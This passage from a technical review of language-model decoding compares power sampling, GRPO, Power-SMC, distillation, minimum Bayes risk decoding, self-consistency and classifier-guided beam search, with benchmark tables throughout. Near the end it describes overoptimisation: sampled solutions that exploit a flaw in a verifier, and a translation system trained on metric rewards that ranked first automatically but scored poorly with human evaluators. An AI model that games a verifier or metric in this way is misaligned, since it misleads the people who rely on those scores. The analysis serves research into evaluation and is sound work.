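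For real texts, the sampler may need exponentially many steps to reach its target. Karan and Du build the answer in blocks so that each stage starts from a reasonable text, but ten steps per block are not guaranteed to reach the target. Even with so few steps, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

### Scores against reinforcement learning

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by sharpening what a base model can already do. To test whether sampling could match it, Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO. This reinforcement learning method draws several answers to each problem, checks whether they are correct, and makes the better ones more probable. They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Microsoft's Phi family:

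| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
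| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. GRPO had trained only on mathematics problems, so the programming comparison tests how well that training transfers to programming. For Phi it transferred badly, and GRPO scored lower on HumanEval than ordinary sampling. The 60-point gap between power sampling and GRPO on that benchmark therefore reflects a failed training run as well as good sampling.

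Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from the lower temperature. On MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling added for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and for 13.0 of the 20.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Sharpening whole texts might explain the remaining six to eight points.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Karan and Du measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. GRPO's score levelled off as k grew, while power sampling's continued to rise until it matched that of ordinary sampling. Power sampling didn't shorten the answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they averaged 679 tokens with power sampling, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling and 671 for GRPO.

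### Faster samplers

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid the repeated rewriting by choosing each token with a look ahead. They show that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are proportional to

p(token)ᵅ × Σ p(continuation | token)ᵅ,

where the sum runs over everything that could follow the token. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. In the two-token example with α = 2, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for B. Multiplying by 0.6² and 0.4² gives 0.036 and 0.131, so the first token is B 78% of the time.

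A real model has too many possible continuations to add up, so Ji and colleagues estimate the sum. They take the most probable candidates for the next token and generate several continuations of each. Using so few continuations biases the estimate, and they reduce this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each continuation left out in turn. They report that their method takes less than a tenth as long as Metropolis–Hastings.

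*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidates in parallel at a temperature of 1/α, without looking ahead, and gives each one a weight. At every step, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α. This sum is large when the model is confident about the next token. In the two-token example, about 44 of the 64 candidates start with A and 20 with B. The second step multiplies the weights of the A candidates by 0.1 and those of the B candidates by 0.82, so the B candidates end up with 79% of the total weight.

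The program checks the weights every 64 tokens. If they are too uneven, it discards candidates with low weights and copies those with high weights. It also raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that it doesn't discard promising approaches too early. At the end it draws one candidate according to the weights.

Azizi and colleagues compared the accuracy of these samplers on MATH500 and the time they take:

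| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 69.0% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 74.8% | 18–28 |
| Look-ahead sampling | 70.8% | 75.8% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 76.1% | 1.5–1.6 |

Power-SMC is fast because a graphics processor can extend 64 candidates at once, but it still does far more computation than ordinary sampling. Best-of-N, which finishes the same number of candidates and then picks one by log-probability, scored only 67.0% and 71.4%, so selecting during generation worked better here.

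Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep Metropolis–Hastings but change where it starts rewriting. A solution usually contains a few important decisions, such as whether to use induction, followed by many tokens that carry them out. If the decision comes near the start of a long text, a position chosen at random will nearly always fall after it, so the sampler will only rewrite details. Zhou et al. therefore choose positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, meaning that several continuations have become plausible.

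To check that such positions matter, they rewrote solutions starting from the positions with the largest and smallest jumps. With 16 rewrites from each position, the number of different final answers averaged 63% of the number of rewrites after large jumps and 47% after small ones. They also proved that, in a simplified model where all lines of reasoning are about equally probable, the number of steps needed depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens.

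On MATH500, the change raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Phi-4-mini-instruct the gain was only 0.1 points.

### Training the model to do without a sampler

All these samplers have to run again for every question. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to produce sharpened answers in a single generation. They use a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs or probabilities.

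The model being trained, called the student, writes 16 candidate answers to each training question. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, scores them, and the Power-SMC procedure discards some candidates and copies others while they are still being written. The student then trains on the finished answers, with more weight on those that the teacher's power distribution favours. The method doesn't use the correct answers to the training questions.

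On 250 MATH500 problems, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one candidate and 79.2% with sixteen. After training, it scored 78.4% with one candidate. Training therefore raised the score by 11.6 points, nearly as much as the 12.4 points gained by using sixteen candidates. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more points.

The training also improved other models. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 65.5% to 78.25% on MATH500. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been through reinforcement learning, rose from 47.1% to 51.5%, although lowering its temperature had not helped. These replications matter because, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness. Scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, also rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points, even though all the training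 questions were mathematical.

They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for the same number of steps. Their method scored about four points higher on MATH500, but both runs were small by the standards of reinforcement learning. In 39% of GRPO's groups, every answer earned the same reward, so those groups gave no training signal. The comparison doesn't show which method would score higher in larger runs.

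Higher scores alone don't prove that the student learned the power distribution, so the researchers also estimated how much sharpening it had absorbed. They expressed this as an exponent, the power to which the original model's next-token distributions would have to be raised to match the student's. The target was 4, but a smaller student with 1.5 billion parameters reached at most 2.02. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher at low temperature gave 1.14.

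### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers work simply because they search for probable texts. With realistic amounts of computation, none of the three they examined comes close to the power distribution, and the exact exponent makes little difference.

At high exponents, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts nearly every change that makes the text more probable and rejects nearly every other change, because the log-probabilities of the two versions differ so much. It then stays near one probable text instead of exploring others. Look-ahead sampling averages terms that differ by very large factors, so the most probable continuation determines the result.

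Power-SMC loses most of the variety among its candidates. Talwar and colleagues found that after 64 tokens, its 64 candidates were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones. By the end, all 64 came from six distinct beginnings. The log-probabilities of its outputs also hardly changed when they varied the exponent from 1.5 to 4, whereas a sampler that reached its target would produce more probable texts at higher exponents.

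If the samplers are only searching for probable texts, a search that doesn't use the power distribution should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried a search that generates 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. They also tried ordinary best-of-N, choosing the answer with the highest total log-probability or the highest average log-probability per token.

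For comparison, they trained models to match the power distribution directly, using reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward. They call this method Power-RLOO. Its training loss equals the KL divergence from the power distribution plus a constant, so they could track whether it was getting closer to the target. These are the scores with an exponent of 4, with MATH500 first and GPQA second:

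| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% / 28.6% | 73.1% / 35.9% | 38.9% / 29.1% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% / 31.4% | 75.4% / 35.1% | 41.7% / 29.4% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% / 31.9% | 76.9% / 35.8% | 46.6% / 28.0% |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6% / 32.2% | 75.9% / 36.5% | 43.8% / 28.6% |
| Best-of-N, average per token | 67.2% / 32.2% | 77.0% / 36.5% | 43.8% / 28.7% |
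| Keep the best four every 64 tokens | 70.0% / 29.7% | 76.9% / 32.6% | 45.6% / 26.5% |
| Power-RLOO | very short outputs | 78.4% / 41.0% | 43.6% / 29.2% |

On MATH500, a search that keeps the best four candidates scored within a point of Power-SMC for every model, so the gain there doesn't seem to depend on sampling correctly from the power distribution. On GPQA, this search did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models, and Power-SMC never beat low-temperature sampling by more than 0.7 points. GPQA's hardest subset has 198 questions, so one point is about two questions.

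Talwar and colleagues conclude that the power distribution may not be a worthwhile target, but their results are more mixed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method most faithful to that distribution scored highest on both benchmarks, leading by 4.5 points on GPQA. They also write that best-of-N by average log-probability beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their table shows the opposite for both models with results.

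For the base model, best-of-N did no better than low-temperature sampling when it chose the answer with the highest total log-probability, which is the one closest to the mode. Choosing by average log-probability per token added about four points. Keeping the best four candidates also uses total log-probability, but it mostly compares partial texts of the same length, as beam search does. Probability was therefore more useful when short answers didn't have a built-in advantage.

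The entropy-based sampler provides some evidence that careful search still works better than simply selecting among samples. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu compared it with best-of-N, which used about the same number of tokens and chose answers by average log-probability. The sampler scored higher than best-of-N at low temperature in five of six tests. This fits Talwar and colleagues' view that the samplers are search methods, but it suggests that some search methods work better than others.

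### Why a faithful method can produce very short answers

Power-RLOO failed on the base model because the model's outputs collapsed into very short texts. Short texts already tend to be more probable, which is why the empty text was often the mode in translation, and the power distribution magnifies this advantage.

This can happen suddenly as the exponent increases. Suppose that a prompt has 2²⁰, or about a million, equally probable good replies, and that the empty reply has a probability of 1 in 9,000, as it typically did for LLaMA-7B. Ordinary sampling produces the empty reply about 0.01% of the time. With an exponent of 2 it appears 1.3% of the time, and with an exponent of 4 it appears 99.4% of the time.

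Talwar and colleagues argue that the other samplers avoid the collapse because they don't converge. These samplers build on text that the model has already started to write at low temperature, so a very short answer may never come up. Talwar and colleagues think instruction-tuned models are less prone to the collapse because training on conversations has taught them how long an answer should be, which makes very short replies less probable.

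The collapse in their experiment suggests that short texts have a large share of the probability in the power distribution, or at least that training can easily get stuck on them. It doesn't prove that the base model's mode is a very short text. Power-RLOO minimises the KL divergence in the direction that heavily penalises the model for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, but only lightly penalises it for never producing some of the probable ones. Training can therefore settle on one part of the target and miss the rest.

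Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained base models with their distillation method, but without this collapse. One possible reason is that their sampler corrects for length. After a candidate ends, its weight continues to fall at the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early gives it no advantage. This correction makes the sampler depart slightly from the power distribution, which may be part of why the method works.

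Sharpening can also shorten a model's reasoning without producing an empty answer. Azizi and colleagues found that sampling at low temperature reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HumanEval from 46.8% to 40.8%. They attribute this to strong sharpening from the first token, which makes the model finish its reasoning too quickly. Power-SMC, which barely sharpens the start of the text, raised the score to 50.6%.

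### Majority votes can get worse

Sharpening can raise the accuracy of single answers and still make a majority vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of majority voting by up to 18.5 percentage points, even when it increased the total probability of correct solutions.

For example, suppose a model is tested on two questions. The first is the earlier one, with 60 correct solutions at 1% each and one wrong solution at 10%. The second has one correct solution at 30% and 70 wrong ones at 1% each, all with different answers. With many ordinary samples, a majority vote gets both questions right, because the correct answer is the most common one. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 raises the average probability of a correct answer from 45% to 62%. But the wrong solution to the first question now has a probability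 of 53%, so the vote gets only the second question right.

Voting works better when many different solutions lead to the same answer, and sharpening removes many of those solutions. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the amount of sharpening for each problem and limit how much it suppresses moderately probable solutions. Combined with a weighted vote, this reversed the losses and outperformed standard methods that use several samples.

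Voting also makes some comparisons between sharpening methods misleading. Xiao and colleagues vary the exponent for each question, raising it if the more probable answers tend to agree with the other samples. Their method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's fixed exponent. Some of the difference probably comes from voting, because Xiao and colleagues' method finishes with a majority vote over many samples, while Karan and Du's score is for single answers.

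### How close did these methods get to the mode?

Even with an exponent of 4, a long sampled text is typically still far from the mode. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an exponent of 4 makes it land heads about 84% of the time. A typical sequence of 100 flips then has about 84 heads, and the mode, which is 100 heads, appears about once in 67 million samples. A long answer from a language model is likely to behave similarly.

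Karan and Du found that an exponent of 4 worked best on MATH500 and that accuracy changed little for exponents above 2. The best amount of sharpening might be moderate, or the sampler might produce much the same texts whatever exponent it is given, as Talwar and colleagues argue. The distillation results are limited in a similar way, because the absorbed exponent never rose much above 2.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that moving a base model partway towards its more probable solutions improves its answers to mathematics problems when it gives only one answer to each. Lowering the temperature is enough to get much of that gain, and most of the rest comes from searching for probable texts while keeping their length reasonable. The evidence is weaker for science questions and for models that have already had extensive training in reasoning.

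None of the experiments found the exact mode of a model's solutions, so they can't show whether sharpening a model all the way to its mode would help. By Xiao and colleagues' result, that depends on how often the mode is correct. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the more faithful approximation did best, so the model's mode may be a sensible solution on many problems. The base model's collapse suggests that its mode may often be a text that stops before solving the problem.

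## Which decision rules choose well without seeking the mode?

Sharpening favours individually probable texts, so it can fail when the right answer's probability is spread across many different texts. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding avoids this by counting the probability of similar texts towards each text's score. Self-consistency adds up the probability of all solutions with the same final answer. Two other methods use a second model, one to steer the search away from known failures and the other to pick the best of several samples.

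### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

MBR decoding needs a utility function u(h, r), which measures how good a candidate h would be if r were the right answer. In translation, u can be a metric such as BLEU or METEOR, with r in place of the human translation. The decoder doesn't know the right answer, so it averages over everything the model might write. It outputs the candidate h that maximises

Σ p(r | x) × u(h, r),

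where the sum runs over all complete outputs r. This sum is the candidate's expected utility.

Suppose a model gives the empty text probability 0.10 and each of twelve paraphrases of a good translation probability 0.075. The utility of a pair of texts is 1 if they are identical, 0.8 if they are different paraphrases, and 0 if one is a paraphrase and the other is empty.

| Candidate | Probability | Expected utility |
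|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0.100 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.100 |
| Any one paraphrase | 0.075 | 0.075 × 1 + 11 × 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.735 |

MAP decoding outputs the mode, which here is the empty text. MBR decoding outputs a paraphrase, because each paraphrase has high utility when scored against the other eleven. The exact utility between paraphrases hardly matters, since MBR would choose the empty text only if that utility were below about 0.03.

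Eikema and Aziz point out that MAP decoding is a form of MBR decoding, with a utility of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. A candidate's expected utility is therefore its probability. This utility gives no credit to a translation that differs from the reference by one word, which isn't how people grade translations.

### Why sampling suits this rule

A program can estimate a candidate's expected utility by drawing n outputs from the model and averaging the candidate's utility against each one. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of this average is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 with 100 samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible texts or the candidate's probability.

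In the example, even 30 samples typically give estimates within about 0.05 of the true values, 0.735 and 0.100. If a million paraphrases, rather than twelve, shared the total probability of 0.90, each would have a probability below one in a million, and a program would need more than three million samples for a 95% chance of drawing any particular one. But each would still have an expected utility of 0.72, and 30 samples would estimate it about as well as before.

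Real translation models often produce 1,000 different translations in 1,000 samples. If one is empty, counting how often each text appears can't distinguish it from the other 999, as Eikema and Aziz note. Expected utility gives the empty translation a low score because it resembles almost none of the others.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, extend the argument from scoring one candidate to choosing among n sampled ones. They bound the regret, which is how much expected utility the chosen text loses compared with the best possible text when human answers serve as the references. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

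3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W.

Here d is the number of dimensions in the vectors the utility function uses to represent texts, and W measures the distance between the model's distribution and the human one. The first two terms shrink as n grows, but W doesn't, so more samples can't make up for a poor model.

The theorem's convergence rate is more useful than the numerical values of its bound. With 768 dimensions, a common size, the bound's second term is about 2.6 at 1,000 samples, but regret can never exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the utility is the inner product of two vectors, which excludes COMET and MetricX, two leading translation metrics.

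Ichihara and colleagues derive a bound for MAP decoding that shrinks at the same rate, but it limits the loss in probability rather than in utility. If the mode has a probability of 0.001, every text has a probability within 0.1 of the mode's, so a guarantee of being that close is worthless.

### The search over candidates is still hard

Sampling makes it easy to score one candidate, but applying the rule exactly means finding the best of all possible texts. MAP decoding is a special case of this problem, so a fast algorithm that worked for every model and utility function would also find the mode. The general problem is therefore NP-hard. The pruning that made exact search for the mode feasible doesn't work here, because adding a token can raise a text's expected utility even though it never raises its probability. The program therefore can't safely discard a partial text with a low score.

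In practice, the program considers only texts it has sampled. Using the same n samples as candidates and references takes n² comparisons, which is 900 for 30 samples and 65,536 for 256. Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility. The last column below shows the score they would have got by using the human translation to pick the best of the 30.

| Direction | One sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of the 30 |
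|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

MBR decoding was far better than a single sample in every translation direction, but it beat beam search only when translating into Nepali and Sinhala. The samples always included better translations than the ones beam search found, so much of the remaining difficulty was in picking them out. The scores are biased in favor of MBR decoding because METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to grade them.

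For some outputs, a program can compute the best answer instead of searching for it. If the answer is a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the average of the sampled numbers, even if the model never produced that average. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to language model answers that have a known structure. The computed answers were better than those chosen by MBR decoding over raw text, which can only pick a response the model has already generated.

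### MBR decoding in recent translation systems

MBR decoding is now common in competitive translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven of the 36 teams that entered this annual competition said they used it. One of the eleven, Algharb, came first for English to Chinese. Human evaluators scored it 88.4 out of 100, compared with 82.1 for the professional human translation.

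Algharb also had extra training and used a separate model to estimate translation quality, so its results can't be attributed to MBR decoding alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, placing in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. The organisers ran it with an ordinary prompt at a temperature of zero, so a strong enough model can do very well without MBR decoding.

The main weakness of MBR decoding is that it favours whichever metric serves as the utility. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured this with a small English-to-German model. BLEU and chrF compare the surface of two texts, chrF by their runs of characters. BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore use neural networks to compare meaning. The table shows how each score changed, relative to output without MBR decoding,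 when the program chose among 256 samples:

| Utility | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |

Each metric rose most when it was the utility used to choose the output. Choosing by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Two variants of MBR decoding showed the same pattern. Using more samples as references helped, but with diminishing returns. With chrF as the utility, the chrF score rose from 50.4 with 4 references to 52.2 with 32, and only to 52.5 with 256.

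These changes in BLEU, BLEURT and BERTScore don't establish whether the translations got better or worse, because BLEU is a poor guide to human judgements and neural metrics can miss the same errors. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overestimated the quality of MBR output even when a different neural metric had been the utility. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that optimising one metric strongly distorts the scores that related metrics give to individual translations. The common precaution of grading with a different but similar metric is therefore not enough.

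Kovacs and colleagues found that MBR decoding did better in human evaluations when it averaged several utility metrics instead of using one. Soetedjo and colleagues instead try to remove noise from the scores of a single metric. They put the utilities in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each reference, then keep only the few strongest patterns. This improved scores on other metrics when the utility was a neural metric, but worked less well for surface metrics such as BLEU.

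*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) addresses another flaw: some metrics' scores change when the candidate and reference swap places. BLEU, for example, penalises a candidate that is shorter than the reference, but not one that is longer. The method scores each pair in both directions and adjusts the weight of each part. In 12 translation tests, the effect of the weights depended mainly on the metric and was fairly consistent across languages. But the same metric was again used both to choose outputs and to grade them, so the gains may partly reflect metric bias.

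### Self-consistency

Answers to mathematics problems have a simpler kind of similarity, since two solutions either reach the same final answer or don't. Self-consistency, the majority vote over sampled solutions, uses only this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to sum over reasoning paths. If r is a path and a is the answer it reaches, the probability of the answer is

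p(a | x) = Σ p(r, a | x),

where the sum runs over all paths r. The vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability. It therefore seeks a mode, but the mode of the final answer rather than of the complete text. It is also MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two solutions reach the same answer and 0 otherwise.

The most probable reasoning path can lead to the wrong answer even when the most probable answer is right. One of Wang and colleagues' test problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The distance between the stops is 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 miles. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model did not subtract the last 15 miles and gave 40, while two of its sampled solutions gave 25.

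Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable path, so suppose for illustration that the path to 40 is the most probable, with a probability of 0.10. Nine differently worded paths to 25 have a probability of 0.06 each, for a total of 0.54, and various other wrong answers share the rest, with no more than 0.05 each. Among 40 samples, the answer 25 would get about 22 votes and the answer 40 about four.

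The number of samples needed depends on how far the leading answer is ahead of the others, not on the probability of any single reasoning path. The vote can therefore work with paths hundreds of tokens long, even if the model never produces the same one twice.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem and took a vote on the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the full probability of its solution gave only 59.9%. Sampling already produces probable solutions more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice.

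They also compared voting with beam search on UL2, a weaker model. On a set of algebra questions, the most probable solution that beam search found was correct 23.6% of the time with a beam width of 1 and 16.1% with a width of 10. A single sampled solution was correct 19.7% of the time, and a vote among 10 was correct 25.3% of the time. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and UL2 was never far above that. On a second set of problems, the two methods scored about the same.

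Voting fails when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and drawing more samples then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, and two essays almost never match exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to open-ended text with a good measure of whether two outputs agree. That would make it much like MBR decoding with a graded utility.

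### Steering beam search away from known failures

Yoshida and colleagues still look for the most probable text, but only among texts with a chosen attribute, which they call attribute-conditional search. Their exact searches for the most probable text of a given length were one form of it, and often found good translations that were only slightly less probable than an empty mode. Exact search is too slow for longer texts, and outputs can have problems other than length, so they also developed an approximate version that uses a classifier to guide beam search.

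The target is the most probable text with some attribute a, such as "has 20 tokens" or "is a good reply". By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given the attribute is proportional to the text's probability multiplied by the probability that it has the attribute. Beam search can therefore rank partial texts by

log p(partial text | x) + log p(a | partial text, x).

A small classifier, trained on the model's own outputs, estimates the second term. It predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, so the search can drop unpromising beginnings early. The score includes only the latest prediction, not the sum of all earlier ones, so classifier errors don't build up over the text.

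In the "vielen Dank" example, beam search with a width of 3 returned the empty translation, which had a probability of 0.200, ahead of "thank you" with 0.189. If a classifier gives the empty translation a 1% chance of being good and "thank you" a 90% chance, multiplying these by the original probabilities gives scores of 0.002 and 0.170, and the search returns "thank you".

Yoshida and colleagues first tested the method on Chinese-to-English translation, with the length of the human translation as the attribute. For comparison, they ran an ordinary beam search that had to end the text at exactly that length. With a beam width of 5, the search with the classifier found a more probable translation for 62.5% of sentences, and the ordinary search for 26.4%. With a width of 20, the figures were 50.3% and 29.3%.

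The ordinary search often reached the required length mid-sentence. For a sentence about rain not helping, its 16-token output broke off after "It's raining that doesn't". The guided search found a complete sentence that was about 9,000 times as probable. It also raised BLEURT scores from 59.9 to 63.9 at a width of 5, although BLEU barely changed. In this test, the more probable translations of the right length were also somewhat better. A practical system would have to predict the length, since it wouldn't have the human translation.

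For LLaMA-7B, the attribute was whether the text was a good reply. A reward model, a network trained to predict how much people will like a reply, labelled the classifier's training examples. Human raters preferred the guided search to ordinary beam search by 55.0% to 30.5%, but the reward model's scores favoured it by a much wider margin, 64.9% to 18.1%. As with MBR decoding, scores from the model that had shaped the outputs overstated the improvement.

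Avoiding empty replies explains only part of this gain. When ordinary beam search returned a non-empty reply, the guided search still got a higher reward for 59.9% of prompts and a lower one for 19%.

### Choosing with a verifier or reward model

A simpler way to use a second model is to draw N outputs and keep the one it scores highest. The second model can be a verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct, or a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The language model's probabilities affect which outputs are likely to be drawn, but not which of them is kept. The mode therefore has no advantage in the final choice, and an empty reply is rejected as long as the second model scores it below another of the N outputs.

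Wang and colleagues cite an early result by Cobbe and colleagues (2021) on the same school mathematics problems. A version of GPT-3 trained on such problems got 35% right, and adding a verifier of the same size raised this to 55%. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of methods for reasoning models, describes combining verifiers with voting by sampling many solutions and then applying a verifier to the most common answer.

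Selection by a verifier is only as good as the verifier, and drawing more samples can make its mistakes more costly. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct and the verifier gives them a score of 0.9. Another 39% are wrong and get 0.2. The last 1% are also wrong, but they exploit a flaw in the verifier and get 0.99. Choosing the highest score gives a correct solution if the N samples include at least one correct solution and none that exploit the flaw:

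| Samples | Chance that the chosen solution is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

A few samples help a great deal, but a large enough set almost always includes a solution that the verifier scores too highly because of a flaw. This problem is called overoptimisation. If the verifier had no such flaw, as with a program that correctly checks formal proofs, accuracy would keep rising with the number of samples.

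Training a model to score well on a metric creates the same pressure as selecting outputs for it. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system in the 2025 translation competition, was trained by reinforcement learning with two automatic metrics as the reward. It came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human evaluators often preferred other systems. For English to Icelandic, they gave it 63.2 points, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training signal may explain the difference. The system still came second for English to Chinese and was the best of the smaller open models for ten language pairs.

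Its result for English to Egyptian Arabic is weaker evidence of overoptimisation, although it looks far worse. The automatic metrics ranked the system first, but human evaluators gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. They also scored several general-purpose systems below 4, so the metrics seem to have failed to capture something important about this language pair, whether or not a system had trained on them.

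*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use MBR decoding or choose among candidates with a quality-estimation model. The organisers combined several kinds of metric, including scores from general language models, to reduce this bias, but some teams had already used one of those scores as a reward.

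Researchers can limit the problem by using different metrics to select and grade outputs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one quality-estimation model to choose among sampled translations and grades the results with five other metrics. Because related metrics can share errors, it also includes a human evaluation of the English-to-Japanese translations.

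## If the mode is often poor, what does NP-hardness still rule out?

If a translation model's mode is an empty text, a user loses nothing when the decoder fails to find it. The objection that NP-hardness therefore doesn't matter is right about MAP decoding of open-ended text. Beam search translated better than exact search largely because it missed the mode, and finding the mode faster wouldn't help a user who wants a story if the mode is a bad one.

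But the hardness proofs don't depend on the mode being bad. In Pachet and Roy's model, the mode is a solution to a logical formula whenever the formula has one, which is what a user would want. The same model can be used to show that other tasks are hard, including some ordinary requests such as writing a line of verse with exactly twelve syllables.

### Texts that must meet an exact requirement

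The ideal way to enforce a requirement is to keep only the texts that meet it and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Statisticians call this conditioning. It doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of acceptable texts. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a model is 100 times as likely to write that people first grew potatoes in South America as to write that they first grew them in Africa. If both sentences meet the requirement, the first is still 100 times as probable after conditioning.

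To produce such a text one token at a time, a program needs to know how likely each choice is to lead to an acceptable text. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule:

p(token | prefix, requirement) = p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix).

Here h is the probability that the model, continuing from a given beginning, writes a text that meets the requirement. The model supplies the first factor directly, but computing h means summing over every possible continuation.

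Pachet and Roy prove that this kind of sum is #P-hard to compute even if the only requirement is a fixed length. Their model writes m random bits and stops immediately if the bits satisfy a formula. The total probability of texts that stop after m bits is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. For the earlier three-variable formula, this total is 2/8, and multiplying by 8 gives the number of solutions, 2. A program that could compute this total for every model could count the solutions of every formula.

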